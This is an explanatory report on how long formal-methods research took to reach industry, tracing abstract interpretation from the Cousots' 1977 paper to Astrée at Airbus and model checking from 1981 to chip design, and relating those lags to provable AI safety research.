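# How long formal methods research takes to reach industry, and what that means for provable AI safety

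## What is a formal method, and how is the delay before its use measured?

A formal method is a technique that uses mathematics and logic to establish that a program or circuit has a stated property. The property may be small, such as that a program never divides by zero, or large, such as that the core of an operating system behaves exactly as specified. Engineers use formal methods mainly where faults are dangerous or expensive to repair, as in aircraft controls and processors. Many programming languages also include a light formal method, type checking, though few of the programmers who rely on it would call it that.

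Several of the field's best-known ideas took between one and four decades to reach routine industrial use. They include abstract interpretation (computing a deliberate over-estimate of everything a program might do), model checking (automatically searching the states a system can reach) and Hindley–Milner type inference (having a compiler infer what kind of data each part of a program handles). A more recent case is seL4, an operating-system kernel with a computer-checked proof that its code meets its specification.

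Provable AI safety research aims at mathematical guarantees about the behaviour or effects of AI systems. The delay matters to its funders because they are partly paying for by-products that would be useful even if the main aim failed. If AI able to do most human intellectual work arrives within about five years, by-products that take fifteen years to reach working engineers will come too late to help.

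### Proof, testing and specifications

A function that computes the absolute value of a whole number returns x if x is zero or more, and −x otherwise. On a computer that stores whole numbers in 32 bits, x can have about 4.3 billion values, from −2,147,483,648 to 2,147,483,647. A tester who tries a thousand of them at random will almost certainly see only correct answers, but the function fails on one input, −2,147,483,648. Negating it should give 2,147,483,648, which is one more than the maximum, so in the usual machine arithmetic the result wraps round to −2,147,483,648 and the function returns a negative number.

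Anyone who tries to prove the function correct soon runs into this input, because the proof goes by cases. If x is zero or more, the function returns x, which is not negative. If x is below zero, the function returns −x, and the proof needs −x to be positive. That is true for every negative number except the smallest, so the proof fails. The engineer must either change the code or add a condition that no other part of the program ever passes in the smallest number. With that condition, the proof succeeds and covers the other 4,294,967,295 inputs without anyone having to run the function.

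A fast computer could try every value of one 32-bit input, but two such inputs have 2<sup>64</sup> possible pairs of values, which would take about 585 years to test at a billion tests a second. Testing also takes too long to measure the probability of very rare failures. To measure a failure probability of one in a billion for a one-hour flight, engineers would have to run the system for more than a billion hours, which is about 114,000 years. Proof avoids this problem for design errors, but it doesn't help with physical faults such as a broken wire.

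A specification is a precise statement of what a system must do or must never do. "The result is never negative" is a poor specification for the absolute-value function, since a function that always returns 7 satisfies it. A better one adds that the result must equal the input or its negative. A proof establishes only that the program meets the specification, under certain assumptions about the compiler and the hardware. It cannot establish that the specification captures what people wanted.

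An analysis is sound if it never declares a system free of an error that the system has. A sound tool that checks for arithmetic overflow must raise a warning at −x unless it can prove that x is never the smallest representable integer. Sometimes the rest of the program does rule that value out but the tool can't prove it, so the warning is a false alarm. A tool that warned about every line of every program would be sound but useless. The hard part is keeping soundness while reducing false alarms to a number that engineers will tolerate. Many commercial bug-finders give up soundness instead and miss some errors.

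Huisman, Gurov and Malkis write in *Formal Methods From Academia to Practice A Travel Guide* that these varied methods are all based on precise mathematical descriptions of how programs behave. They add that a stronger guarantee usually takes more work to get. Type checkers take relatively little work, while proof assistants, which are programs in which people or AI systems write proofs that the computer checks, take a great deal. Because the effort varies so much, there is little reason to expect one typical delay for all formal methods.

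### Which events start and stop the clock

The early history of program proof shows how much a measured delay depends on the starting date. In 1949 Alan Turing explained to a conference in Cambridge how to check a program by attaching statements that must hold at given points in it. His talk had no known influence. Robert Floyd published similar ideas in 1967, and Tony Hoare developed them further in 1969. That year James King also completed a doctoral thesis at Carnegie Mellon on a working program verifier. Yet in the early 1990s researchers were still asking whether formal methods could ever be a viable part of industrial development. By 1990 the delay was already 41 years counted from Turing's talk, 23 from Floyd's paper and 21 from King's tool.

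An adoption lag therefore needs two names attached to it. It is the number of years between a named starting event for an idea and a named event of industrial use. Five events are useful because historians can usually put at least an approximate date on them:

1. **First publication:** the earliest paper or thesis that sets out the idea. Where somebody later rediscovered it, as Floyd did, both dates belong in the record.
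2. **First working tool:** the first program that applies the idea to problems of industrial size. King's verifier, which dealt with short programs on whole numbers, does not qualify.
3. **First industrial use:** the first use of the idea on a real product, often with its inventors' help.
4. **Routine use:** use by ordinary engineers as a normal part of development.
5. **Majority use:** use by more than half of the engineers or firms for whom the idea is suitable.

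The research phase of the lag runs from first publication to a tool that works on problems of industrial size. The uptake phase runs from that tool to routine use in products. Majority use comes after both phases, and a technique can succeed commercially without reaching it.

Separating the two phases matters because money has different effects in each. A long research phase usually means that the necessary science or computing power was missing. If the tool exists and nobody uses it, more theorems are unlikely to help. Other accounts of computing research divide the delay similarly. *What Next?*, a list of long-range research goals for information technology, says many government-funded ideas take five or ten years to become a product and another five or ten to become a billion-dollar industry. Studies of lags in medicine and economics use other endpoints.

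The five dates are not equally reliable. Papers carry a date, though the work in them is always somewhat older. Industrial use is harder to date. *Lessons from 20 Years of Industrial Formal Methods* points out that companies have less reason than researchers to publicize it. That paper describes trials at the avionics company Rockwell Collins, including proofs about the microcode (the lowest layer of instructions) of two of its own processors. Because an earlier use may have gone unreported, a published date for first industrial use is the latest it could have been. Routine use has no exact start date. The best evidence is usually a company's statement that a tool is now part of its standard process, or the release of a product that includes the tool, so the estimate can easily be off by two or three years.

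### Redwine and Riddle's seventeen years

Most statements about how long software ideas take to spread go back to *Software Technology Maturation* (Redwine and Riddle, 1985), a conference paper written when the US Defense Department was worried that new techniques were not reaching its large software systems fast enough. *Software Technology Maturation and Software Security* (Locklear, 2019) gives the fullest later account of the study. The 1985 study drew on fourteen case studies by specialists, whose subjects included formal verification, compiler construction, structured programming, abstract data types, knowledge-based systems, cost models, the Unix operating system, the Smalltalk-80 programming language and an Air Force regulation.

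Redwine and Riddle divided each history into six phases and looked for the event that ended each one. The descriptions below combine Locklear's account with the one in *The Golden Age of Software Architecture* (Shaw and Clements, 2006).

| Phase | What happens | What marks its end |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Basic research | Researchers investigate ideas and frame the questions | A key idea, or a clear statement of the problem |
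| 2. Concept formulation | Ideas circulate informally; researchers solve parts of the problem | A clear solution in a paper or demonstration |
| 3. Development and extension | Developers make trial uses and generalize the approach | A usable capability |
| 4. Internal enhancement and exploration | The developers apply it to real problems, stabilize it and write training material | Use outside the developers' group |
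| 5. External enhancement and exploration | A wider group does the same | Substantial evidence of value |
| 6. Popularization | Vendors sell and support production-quality versions | Milestones at 40% and 70% of the community |

First publication falls in one of the first two phases of this scheme. The first working tool falls near the end of the development and extension phase, though a "usable capability" is a weaker requirement than a tool that can handle problems of industrial size. Routine use comes in the popularization phase.

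The main finding was that a technology takes 15 to 20 years to mature enough to be popularized. The mean was 17 years, with a range of 11 to 23. Going from a developed technology to wide availability took 7.5 years on average. Riddle had published a similar figure on his own a year earlier, in *The Magic Number Eighteen Plus or Minus Three* (1984). Because he worked on both estimates, their agreement adds little support for the figure.

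Later writers repeat these figures but start the clock at different points. Pfleeger (1999), in *Understanding and Improving Technology Transfer in Software Engineering*, counts the 23 years of the slowest case from concept formulation. Locklear counts them from basic research, and *Revisiting Abstractions for Software Architecture and Tools to Support Them* (2025) does the same for the whole range of 15 to 20 years. The lecture slide *Adoption rate* (1998) gives the starting point only as "idea". The choice of starting point changes the result. Shaw and Clements applied the six phases to software architecture, the study of the large-scale structure of programs, and dated its basic research from 1985, its concept formulation from 1992 and its popularization from 2000. They judged that the field had run "pretty much right on schedule". The delay was 15 years counted from 1985 but eight counted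 from 1992, and eight would be faster than any case Redwine and Riddle reported. Shaw and Clements also left out foundational work of the 1960s and 1970s. One of the field's central ideas, that a software system has many structures, goes back to an observation David Parnas made in 1974, 26 years before popularization.

The 7.5 years are almost certainly part of the 17, rather than an addition that would bring the total to 24.5. In Locklear's account, the 7.5 years run from a developed technology to popularization, which is also where the 17 years end. A technology counts as developed once a usable capability exists, so the 7.5 years should cover the two phases of enhancement and exploration. The only figure available for a single phase is consistent with this. Internal exploration took between 3.8 and 5 years on average, which leaves roughly another three for external exploration. Subtracting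 the 7.5 years from the 17 leaves about nine and a half years for getting from the concept to a usable capability, so on these numbers the research took somewhat longer than the spread.

Seventeen years is probably too low an estimate of the lag from first publication to routine use. If the measurement starts at concept formulation, it misses any earlier publications. It also ends when a technology is ready to be popular, which can be well before ordinary engineers use it. According to Locklear, only six of the fourteen technologies had reached popularization by 1985. An average of complete histories would leave out the other eight, and slow technologies are the most likely to be left out.

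In 1985, Redwine and Riddle placed formal verification in external exploration, meaning that people other than its developers were trying it on real problems but it had not become popular. Counting from Floyd's paper, it was 18 years old and had already taken longer than the mean time to mature. Compiler construction, which they also classed as a "major technology area", had reached popularization in 1975. They observed that such areas mature slowly because particular pieces have to be ready before the whole area can advance. This is a good reason to date abstract interpretation or model checking separately, since verification as a whole has no single first paper or tool.

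Pfleeger, a software-engineering researcher, made a broader complaint of this kind. She wrote that Redwine and Riddle were "somewhat imprecise" about what a technology is and had put processes, standards and products into one sample. An operating system can be installed, a regulation spreads because an authority issues it, and compiler construction is an entire discipline, so an average over all of them describes none of them very well. She asked that future studies sort technologies into classes comparable in size and effect. She did not think the objection invalidated the finding, because the wait was longer than anyone would like for every type of technology. The term "formal methods" has the same problem on a smaller scale. By her account, software engineers did not agree on what it covered, even while the British Ministry of Defence was insisting on formal methods for safety-critical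 systems.

Pfleeger also questioned the milestones of 40% and 70%, because a share of the whole software community is the wrong measure for a technique that only some of its members could ever use. She preferred to count only the people a technology suits, though she admitted they are often hard to identify. The difference is very large for formal methods, since a circuit-verification tool used by every chip designer would still have reached only a small fraction of all engineers. The sociologist Everett Rogers, whose scheme Pfleeger borrows, divides a likely audience into innovators (2.5%), early adopters (13.5%), an early majority (34%), a late majority (34%) and laggards (16%). On that scale, majority use begins where the early majority ends, at 50%, which is between Redwine and Riddle's two milestones.

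According to Locklear, Redwine and Riddle had too few cases to say what a normal history looks like. They also thought it difficult, and perhaps impossible, to predict one technology's timeline from those of others. Seventeen years is a rough benchmark for a single history, provided that the history starts and stops at comparable events.

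## How long did abstract interpretation take to reach aircraft software?

Patrick and Radhia Cousot set out the general theory of abstract interpretation in a conference paper in 1977. Twenty-six years later, in November 2003, Astrée, an analyser built on the theory, proved that the main flight-control program of the Airbus A340 contained no run-time errors, such as divisions by zero, arithmetic overflows or attempts to read past the end of an array. The slowest technology in Redwine and Riddle's study took 23 years to mature. Astrée did not go on sale until 2009.

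### Finding the range of a variable in a loop

Suppose a program sets x to 0 and then adds 1 to it for as long as x is below 100, and an engineer wants to know every value x can have when the computer reaches the loop's test. Running this program would answer the question, but the values in a flight-control program depend on the sensors, and one run covers only one flight. In the simplest version of abstract interpretation, an analyser keeps an interval for each variable, from its lowest possible value to its highest, instead of a particular value. It then calculates how each instruction changes that interval.

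1. **Start.** Before the first test x is 0, so the interval is [0, 0].
2. **Go round the loop.** The body adds 1, so x comes back to the test as [1, 1]. The analyser merges this with the starting interval and gets [0, 1]. Another round would give [0, 2], and the next [0, 3].
3. **Widen.** At that pace the analyser would need a hundred rounds, and on a loop with no upper limit it would never finish. It therefore compares two successive intervals and pushes any bound that is still moving out to infinity. The lower bound has stayed at 0 and the upper bound has moved from 0 to 1, so the interval becomes [0, ∞).
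4. **Check.** The analyser goes round once more, starting from [0, ∞). The test lets through only values below 100, which leaves [0, 99]. Adding 1 gives [1, 100], and merging with the start gives [0, 100]. This lies inside [0, ∞), so the wide interval covers everything the loop can do.
5. **Narrow.** The last round also produced a better upper bound, so the analyser replaces infinity with 100. One more round from [0, 100] gives [0, 100] again, and the analysis stops.

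The loop ends only when x is at least 100. Since x is also at most 100, it must be exactly 100 afterwards.

The answer is not always this exact. In *Static Analysis and Verification of Aerospace Software by Abstract Interpretation*, Bertrane, Cousot and colleagues analyse a similar loop, in which x starts at 1 and increases by 2 while it is below 100. Inside the loop, the analyser finds the interval [1, 99]. But x is always odd, so the interval includes 49 even numbers that never occur.

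This over-estimate makes the method sound. If the loop uses x to pick an entry from an array numbered 0 to 99, every value in the interval [1, 99] is a valid index, so no real execution can read outside the array. But the over-estimate also causes false alarms. If the loop divides by x − 50, the analyser must warn of a division by zero because 50 lies in the interval, even though x is always odd. A second abstract domain (a kind of property the analyser can track) would remove this false alarm by recording whether each variable is odd or even.

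Extra domains take more time and memory, and no set of them is enough for every program. École Normale Supérieure's *The Astrée Static Analyzer* explains that mathematical results from the 1930s rule out any mechanical method that always answers such questions correctly. A sound tool that always finishes must therefore raise false alarms on some programs. Its designers can still try to avoid false alarms on the programs their users care about.

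### The first industrial tools and the Ariane 5 failure

The 1977 paper is the best starting point because it contains the general theory, but the choice is slightly arbitrary. The Cousots had already presented work in Paris in April 1976 on determining program properties automatically, and *A Personal Historical Perspective on Abstract Interpretation* (Cousot, 2024) begins in 1973, when Radhia Cousot attended a summer school where Edsger Dijkstra demonstrated program proofs. Starting earlier would add one to four years to every figure below.

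Tools aimed at industry appeared in the 1990s. In Germany, researchers at Saarland University used abstract interpretation to predict how a processor's cache (its small, fast memory) behaves, which helps engineers calculate the longest a program can take to run. Six researchers from the university founded the company AbsInt in February 1998. In France, Polyspace sold an analyser that checked programs for run-time errors.

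Between these developments, on 4 June 1996, a run-time error destroyed the first Ariane 5 rocket about 40 seconds after launch. Miné (2012), in *Introduction*, gives the cause as an unprotected conversion of a 64-bit floating-point number to a 16-bit integer. The number was larger than 32,767, the maximum for a signed 16-bit integer, and the resulting error shut the computer down. An interval analyser checks for this kind of error by comparing the range of the number with the range of the type that has to hold it.

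Alain Deutsch, a specialist in abstract interpretation, later co-wrote a 1998 paper on verifying the Ariane 5 software and a 2000 paper, with Jean Souyris of Airbus, on how the technique could affect the cost of checking avionics. The Ariane 5 accident probably sped up industrial trials, but it is a weaker explanation for Astrée, which began five years later. Mauborgne (2014), one of the tool's original developers, traces the project in his lectures, *ASTRÉE*, to Airbus's plans for a very large new aeroplane. It would need so much more software that testing it all in the usual way would cost too much.

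### What Airbus wanted from a tool

Airbus had tried other formal methods first. *Applying Formal Proof Techniques to Avionics Software*, a 1999 paper on computer-aided proof in the tradition of Hoare, lists the requirements for a tool. The first is that it can handle real avionics code written in C. Another is that "standard" software developers can learn and use it.

According to Mauborgne, when Airbus evaluated the available tools in 2001, it had no formal specifications to check its programs against, so the tool had to look for faults that would be errors in any program, such as run-time errors. It also had to deal correctly with floating-point arithmetic, in which the computer rounds nearly every result. Airbus could not investigate large numbers of false alarms or hire highly educated specialists to operate the tool. Because its strict production rules already left very few bugs, it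 had little use for ordinary bug-finders and needed evidence that no bugs remained.

Blanchet, Cousot and colleagues (2003) report in *A Static Analyzer for Large Safety-Critical Software* that they could not ask Airbus to change its production process, even to make small rewrites to library functions that would have made them easier to analyse. Most of the C code was generated automatically from diagrams drawn by control engineers. The researchers were not allowed to see the diagrams, because Airbus kept design and verification separate to prevent unproved assumptions from passing between them.

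The strictest demand was for no false alarms at all, and *Experimental Assessment of Astrée on Safety-Critical Avionics Software*, by the Airbus engineers Souyris and Delmas, explains why. Suppose X lies between 0 and 10, and a program computes 1/X on one line and again on the next. Astrée warns only about the first line. It treats the program as stopping there if X is 0, which leaves X between 1 and 10 on the second line. One real error can hide others this way, so the engineers have to investigate every alarm. They do this by working backwards through the code by hand, which is slow and easy to get wrong.

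### What the theory lacked until 2001

Existing analysers fell far short of this standard. Blanchet and colleagues wrote that industrial general-purpose analysers were sound, automatic and able to handle large programs, but not precise or efficient enough. Such a tool typically raised alarms on 5% to 15% of the operations it checked because it could not rule out errors in them. That rate is acceptable in a compiler that removes unnecessary safety checks to make a program faster, since it can leave in any check it can't prove unnecessary. In verification, a person has to examine each alarm. The researchers estimated that a 5% rate on a program of a few hundred thousand lines would mean several person-years of manual proof. Even a 1% rate would leave 1,000 alarms in a program with 100,000 operations.

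The theory showed that for any finite set of programs, some abstract domain gives completely precise results, but it provided no automatic way to find a good one. Patrick Cousot argued that an analyser specialised to one family of programs could be both more precise and faster than a general one. In November 2001, eight researchers at École Normale Supérieure in Paris began building such an analyser from scratch.

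They chose flight-control software of the kind Airbus used. Such a program repeats one cycle for the whole flight, typically every 10 milliseconds, in which it reads the sensors, calculates, sends commands and waits for the next clock tick. It does not request extra memory while it runs, and its functions never call themselves, which removes two of the hardest problems in analysing C. But it has around 10,000 global variables, which any part of the program can change, and a lot of floating-point arithmetic.

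By June 2002 the team had proved a 10,000-line sample free of run-time errors. For the full-size program, they took software that had run for ten years without a run-time error, so nearly every alarm was presumably false. They traced a few alarms back to the point where the analysis had lost precision, improved the analyser there, and ran it again. One improvement typically removed dozens of alarms, and sometimes hundreds.

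Some of the improvements were new abstract domains, one of the first of which dealt with counters. A program may count outside events, and since nothing in the code limits the count, simple interval analysis predicts an overflow. But the program counts each kind of event at most once per cycle, and a ten-hour flight contains only 3.6 million cycles of 10 milliseconds. By relating each counter to the clock, the analyser could prove that the count stays too small to overflow.

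Other alarms arose because intervals treat each variable separately. The octagon domain, which Antoine Miné had recently developed, records relations between two variables of the form ±x ± y ≤ c. An older domain, polyhedra, could express more general relations, but its computing time can grow exponentially with the number of variables, while that of octagons grows with the cube. Octagons were still far too slow for 10,000 variables at once, so the team split the variables into small groups whose members interact in the code. On the main program this produced 2,600 groups of about four variables each, only 400 of which improved the result.

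Digital filters, which smooth sensor readings, needed a domain of their own. One example from École Normale Supérieure calculates each output from the two before it:

next output = 1.5 × (last output) − 0.7 × (output before that) + t

Here t depends only on the inputs. If the last two outputs lie between −M and M, interval arithmetic uses the worst combination, so its upper bound for the next output is 1.5M + 0.7M = 2.2M, plus t. The bound more than doubles each round until the analyser warns of an overflow, even though the filter is stable.

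The new domain tracks successive outputs as a pair (X, Y). Blanchet and colleagues considered filters of the form X′ = aX − bY + t, with b between 0 and 1 and a² less than 4b. They proved that once the pair is inside the ellipse X² − aXY + bY² ≤ k, it stays there, provided that k is at least (T/(1 − √b))², where T is the largest possible size of t. In the example, a² is 2.25 and 4b is 2.8, so the result applies. If the filter starts at zero, its output never exceeds about 13.8 times T, ignoring rounding. The analyser uses a slightly larger ellipse to allow for rounding errors.

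A fourth domain linked true-or-false variables to numbers. Automatically generated code often tests whether X is zero, stores the answer, and uses it much later to decide whether to divide by X. The division is safe, but the analyser can prove this only if it has tracked how the stored answer relates to X.

On the main program, which had 132,000 lines, the analyser raised 1,200 false alarms before these refinements and 11 after them. On some versions of the program it raised three. The team published those figures in June 2003, and by November the analyser raised no false alarms on the A340's flight-control software. The analysis took 80 minutes on an ordinary 2.8 GHz PC and used 300 megabytes of memory.

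A fairer test of usefulness is whether Airbus engineers could get the same result. In *Astrée*, Delmas and Souyris describe their analysis of another control program, which had about 200,000 lines. Each run took six hours.

| Stage of the analysis | Alarms left |
|---|---|
| First run | 467 |
| After making the analyser widen intervals less often | 327 |
| After making it treat each segment of an interpolation table separately | 11 |
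| After dealing with the remaining alarms one by one | 0 |

Some of the last 11 alarms were true. In one place the program checked that two hardware inputs were large enough and then divided by their sum, but the hardware could change the inputs between the check and the division. The engineers describe the user who did this work as a non-expert from industry, which is accurate for most of it, but the first reduction in alarms depended on the researchers in Paris adding a new option to the tool. Delmas and Souyris concluded that a specialised analyser needs a close relationship between one supplier and one customer. The customer has to reveal how its programs work, and the supplier has to be ready to adapt the tool whenever those programs change.

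### From one aeroplane to a commercial product

The A340 proof came long after the aeroplane had entered service, so it demonstrated the method without affecting development. From January 2004 the team extended Astrée to the flight-control code that Airbus was then writing and testing for the A380. Mauborgne reports that this code had 700,000 lines and 30,000 global variables, and that the analysis took six hours and raised no false alarms. Airbus was using the tool operationally by the end of 2004, a few months before the A380's first flight on 27 April 2005. The end of 2004 is the best date for first industrial use by an aircraft maker, and the inventors were still closely involved then.

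Routine use took longer. In 2007 Delmas and Souyris still described transfer to ordinary development teams as a next step, which would require an industrial version of Astrée with lasting support. Airlines fly aeroplanes for decades and Airbus maintains their software for more than 20 years, and a university laboratory can hardly commit to supporting a tool for that long. In 2008 Astrée's owners decided to sell AbsInt the rights to develop and distribute it, and AbsInt put it on the market in December 2009.

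AbsInt had to add a good deal around the analysis itself. Mauborgne lists:

- a graphical interface that organises the hundreds of settings and lets users browse and filter alarms;
- qualification kits, which contain a list of the tool's required functions, test cases for each one and scripts to run them, so that a customer can show the authorities that Astrée works correctly in its own setting;
- a language for writing hints to the analyser in a separate file, since many safety-critical projects forbid a verification tool to modify the source code;
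- a generator that builds the surrounding program loop and a model of the environment;
- connections to the design and testing tools that customers already used;
- a checker for common coding rules.

Industry expected robustness, integration, availability on all platforms and continuing support, none of which makes a proof stronger. Bertrane and colleagues say these expectations were the reason for handing the tool to a company.

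Official recognition came last. DO-178B, the 1992 standard for airborne software, relied mainly on testing. *Testing or Formal Verification* (Moy, Ledinot and colleagues, 2013) reports that the industry began revising it in 2005, largely to accommodate newer practices such as formal verification. The new version, DO-178C, appeared in 2011 with DO-333, a supplement on formal methods. DO-333 lets a manufacturer replace some testing with formal analysis, provided the analysis is sound, which excludes bug-finders that miss some errors.

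Airbus had by then been using Astrée for about seven years, so DO-333 can't have been a condition for its first use. It mattered more for the economics, because a proof that comes on top of every test is an extra expense, while one that replaces tests can save money. Moy and colleagues found that replacing tests with formal verification had been cost-effective for both of the companies they studied, partly because it saved time on work that has to be repeated after each change. (How far certification rules slow down formal methods in general is a separate question.)

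| Event | Date | Years since the 1977 paper |
|---|---|---|
| General-purpose analysers for industry | Late 1990s | About 21 |
| Work on Astrée begins | November 2001 | 24 |
| Proof for the A340 | November 2003 | 26 |
| Operational use on the A380 | End of 2004 | 27 |
| Astrée goes on sale | December 2009 | 32 |
| DO-333 | 2011 | 34 |

The research phase lasted about 21 years if the general-purpose analysers of the 1990s count as the first tools to work on problems of industrial size, since they could process large programs. But they could not prove large flight-control programs free of errors without an impractical amount of manual work, so 26 years is the better figure for aircraft software.

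It is less certain when the uptake phase ended. In *Formal Verification of Avionics Software Products* (2009), Souyris, Wiels and colleagues called formal verification at Airbus "an industrial reality", ten years after their first research results. They meant several tools, not just Astrée. In *Formalise to automate* (2018), another Airbus team, Brahmi, Delmas and colleagues, wrote that such techniques had "come of age" for large-scale use. Routine use could therefore have begun between 2009 and 2018, or 32 to 41 years after the theory. The earlier date seems more likely for Astrée, which by then was a supported product with an established user. The uptake phase would then have lasted about six years.

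### Who uses Astrée now

Airbus remains the best-documented user. AbsInt's customer list also includes the car-parts supplier Helbako, the engine maker MTU (for the emergency generators of power plants), the nuclear company AREVA and the motor and fan maker ebm-papst. The list was still online in late 2025 but is undated, and parts of it must be old, since AREVA's reactor business has been called Framatome since 2018. AbsInt describes its tools as "widely used by key industrial players", but we can't tell from a customer list how many engineers use Astrée or on what share of suitable projects. The list is evidence of routine use at several firms in aviation, cars and energy, but not of majority use, even among makers of safety-critical software.

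AbsInt also lists a 2008 proof about a C version of the docking software of the Jules Verne, a European cargo spacecraft that supplied the International Space Station. The operational software was written in another language, Ada, as Bertrane and colleagues explain, so the proof did not cover the code that flew. The study is better evidence of the work needed to move to a new field. The program had only 14,000 lines and resembled the Airbus software, but it used quaternions, groups of four numbers that describe orientation in space. The researchers had to invent another abstract domain to eliminate the false alarms.

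Programs that run several tasks at once were harder still. Miné's *AstréeA* describes an extension of Astrée for avionics software with about a dozen such tasks and more than 1.5 million lines. The first prototype raised tens of thousands of alarms, which years of further specialisation reduced to around a thousand. In 2015 Miné and Delmas wrote that industry was already using sound analysers for sequential C programs but not for concurrent ones. The commercial version of Astrée now also analyses concurrent programs. *Software Integrity for Safety-Critical Applications*, a 2025 presentation by Kästner of AbsInt, lists data races (conflicting access to the same memory by two tasks) and deadlocks among the errors that Astrée detects.

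## How long did model checking take to reach chip design?

Model checking was first developed for programs that run several tasks at once, the kind that later proved so hard to analyze with Astrée. Errors in these programs depend on timing, so a tester may see one once and never reproduce it. In May 1981 Edmund Clarke and Allen Emerson of Harvard presented a method that searches every state such a system can reach. Chip designers became its main users. Researchers had a version that could handle real circuits by about 1990, but model checking didn't become a normal part of chip design until around 2003, 22 years after the first paper.

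### Checking one property of a shared bus

Temporal logic is a notation for statements about how a system behaves over time. In it, "every request is eventually granted" becomes

G(request → F grant)

where G means "at every moment from now on", F means "now or at some later moment", and the arrow means "if … then". No ordinary test can show that this statement is false, because after any number of clock ticks without a grant, one might still come on the next tick. A model checker can show it.

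Suppose two devices share a bus (the wires that carry data between parts of a computer) and only one of them may use it at a time. Each device is idle (I), waiting (W) or using the bus (U). An idle device may ask for the bus on any tick. A device that gets the bus keeps it for one tick and may then ask again at once. If both are waiting when the bus is free, device 1 always goes first. With WI standing for "device 1 waiting, device 2 idle", the system can move as follows:

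| State | Possible next states |
|---|---|
| II (start) | II, WI, IW, WW |
| WI | UI, UW |
| IW | IU, WU |
| WW | UW |
| UI | II, WI, IW, WW |
| UW | IW, WW |
| IU | II, WI, IW, WW |
| WU | WI, WW |

The ninth combination, UU, is absent because no sequence of moves from the start leads to it. The search has therefore proved that the two devices never use the bus at the same time.

To find out whether device 2 always gets the bus after asking for it, the checker first marks the states in which device 2 is using the bus, IU and WU. It then marks any state whose next states are all marked, since device 2 must eventually get the bus from there. This adds IW. No other state qualifies, so the marking stops. But device 2 is also waiting in WW and UW, which are unmarked, so the property is false.

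The checker can also print a counterexample, a run of the system that breaks the property. Here it is II, WW, UW, with WW and UW then repeating for ever. Device 1 asks again whenever it finishes, and device 2 never gets a turn. Because the run ends in a loop, a few lines can describe an endless failure. Clarke writes in his chapter of *25 Years of Model Checking* (Grumberg and Veith, 2008) that some people use model checking just for the counterexamples.

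A designer could fix this fault by having the circuit remember which device used the bus last and let the other go first. That takes one more bit of memory, which doubles the number of possible combinations from 9 to 18.

### A hundred cash machines

Each extra bit doubles the number of possible states, and each extra component multiplies it by the number of states that component has. Researchers call this growth the state explosion. In *The Beginning of Model Checking*, Emerson (2008) gives the example of a bank with 100 cash machines, each controlled by a circuit with 10 states. The network can have 10<sup>100</sup> states, far more than there are atoms in the observable universe.

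The early model checkers stored every state separately. Clarke doubts that the 1981 algorithm could have handled a system with 1,000 states. After moving to Carnegie Mellon University in 1982, he built an improved algorithm into a tool called EMC, which could check systems of 10,000 to 100,000 states at about 100 states a second. That was enough to find previously unknown errors in several published circuit designs, but real chips were much larger.

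Binary decision diagrams brought the first great improvement. Such a diagram represents a set of states as a flow chart that checks the bits of a state in a fixed order and ends at either "in the set" or "not in the set". Wherever two branches would continue in the same way, they merge. For example, 2<sup>99</sup> of the 100-bit states, or about 6 × 10<sup>29</sup>, contain an even number of 1s. The diagram for this set only has to record whether the count so far is even or odd, so it needs at most two decision points for each bit, or 199 in total.

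Randal Bryant published efficient methods for working with these diagrams in 1986. In the autumn of 1987 Ken McMillan, one of Clarke's graduate students, realised that a model checker could apply its marking procedure to diagrams instead of single states, so that one step might mark billions of states. The resulting technique, symbolic model checking, appeared in print in 1990 with examples of more than 10<sup>20</sup> states. Later refinements raised this to more than 10<sup>120</sup>. These figures somewhat overstate what the method can do, because it works only on systems regular enough to have a small diagram. Emerson notes that the diagrams become too big for some fairly small circuits, and that the usual kind can handle only a few hundred state variables.

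From the late 1990s, model checkers also used SAT solvers, which are programs that look for values of true-or-false variables that make a formula true. In bounded model checking, the engineer chooses a number of steps, and the checker builds a formula that can be made true exactly when some run of that length or less breaks the property. If the solver finds such values, they describe a counterexample. If there are none, the property may still fail in a longer run, and in practice the method can check only a few tens to a few hundred steps. In 2003, McMillan introduced a SAT-based method that can prove a property for runs of any length.

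According to Robert Kurshan, who had been one of the sceptics, SAT solvers let model checkers handle circuits up to a hundred times larger than they could with decision diagrams. But no method was best on every circuit, so Cadence, the design-software company where he later worked, ran several in parallel and stopped the others as soon as one finished.

### Which paper came first

Amir Pnueli proposed temporal logic for reasoning about concurrent programs in 1977. He expected people to write the proofs by hand, but his paper also showed that a computer could in principle decide whether a system with finitely many states satisfies a given formula. Clarke asks whether Pnueli should therefore get the credit for inventing model checking. Emerson points out that the running time of Pnueli's procedure would have grown faster than any fixed tower of exponentials, making it too slow to use in practice.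 The 1981 paper is therefore the better starting point. Counting from 1977 would add four years to each figure below.

Jean-Pierre Queille and Joseph Sifakis had the same idea independently in France. They wrote it up in a technical report in June 1981, a month after Clarke and Emerson's talk, and presented it at a conference in April 1982.

Telephone engineers had been searching state spaces even earlier, without temporal logic. Gerard Holzmann's program Pan found an error in AT&T's switching software on 21 November 1980, before either paper existed. Counting Pan as a model checker would put the first industrial use before the first publication, but Clarke excludes it because users could not give it properties written in a logic. The distinction matters in practice because some errors were hard to describe without one. Gregor Bochmann, another pioneer of protocol checking, recalled that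 researchers could easily describe a deadlock, in which nothing more can happen, but struggled to describe undesirable loops like the one between WW and UW.

### Kurshan's account

Kurshan worked at Bell Labs, AT&T's research organisation, and his chapter *Verification Technology Transfer* is the best first-hand account of how one of these tools reached the market. In 1983 he hand-built a very simplified model of AT&T's software for the X.25 communication standard. His program, an early version of a model checker called COSPAN, reported about a dozen failures. Most came from his simplifications, but two were real bugs. He soon learned to show people bugs instead of proofs. Designers already thought their designs were correct, so a proof didn't impress them, but they could easily see the value of finding a bug they didn't know about.

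Kurshan got to try the method on a chip in 1987. AT&T's marketing department had rejected a proposed communications chip, the packet layer controller, because it would take 30 staff-years to develop. The project manager had read a draft of Kurshan's and suggested building the chip unofficially. Kurshan worked on it full time, the manager contributed his architect and later two more people, and they finished in two years with 6 staff-years of work. They started from a very abstract design and refined it through four levels, each of which was correct by construction if the level above it was. They checked more than 200 properties from the list of things the test group would have tested, and the chip passed its system test easily.

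Six staff-years is impressively few compared with 30, although the 30 was a forecast. The team also included the tool's inventor, and the chip ran only half as fast as expected because of decisions that made verification simpler. An ordinary team building a full-speed chip would probably have saved less.

Kurshan expected so many requests that he planned how to ration his time, but nobody called. When he asked the same development group about its next project, it said it would not use the method again. The engineers doubted that they could apply it without him, and they would not rely on research software that might have nobody to maintain it. They advised him to persuade the computer-aided design (CAD) group, which supported AT&T's engineering software. The CAD group told him to come back when 20 development teams wanted the tool, which he calculated would take 40 years at two years per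 project.

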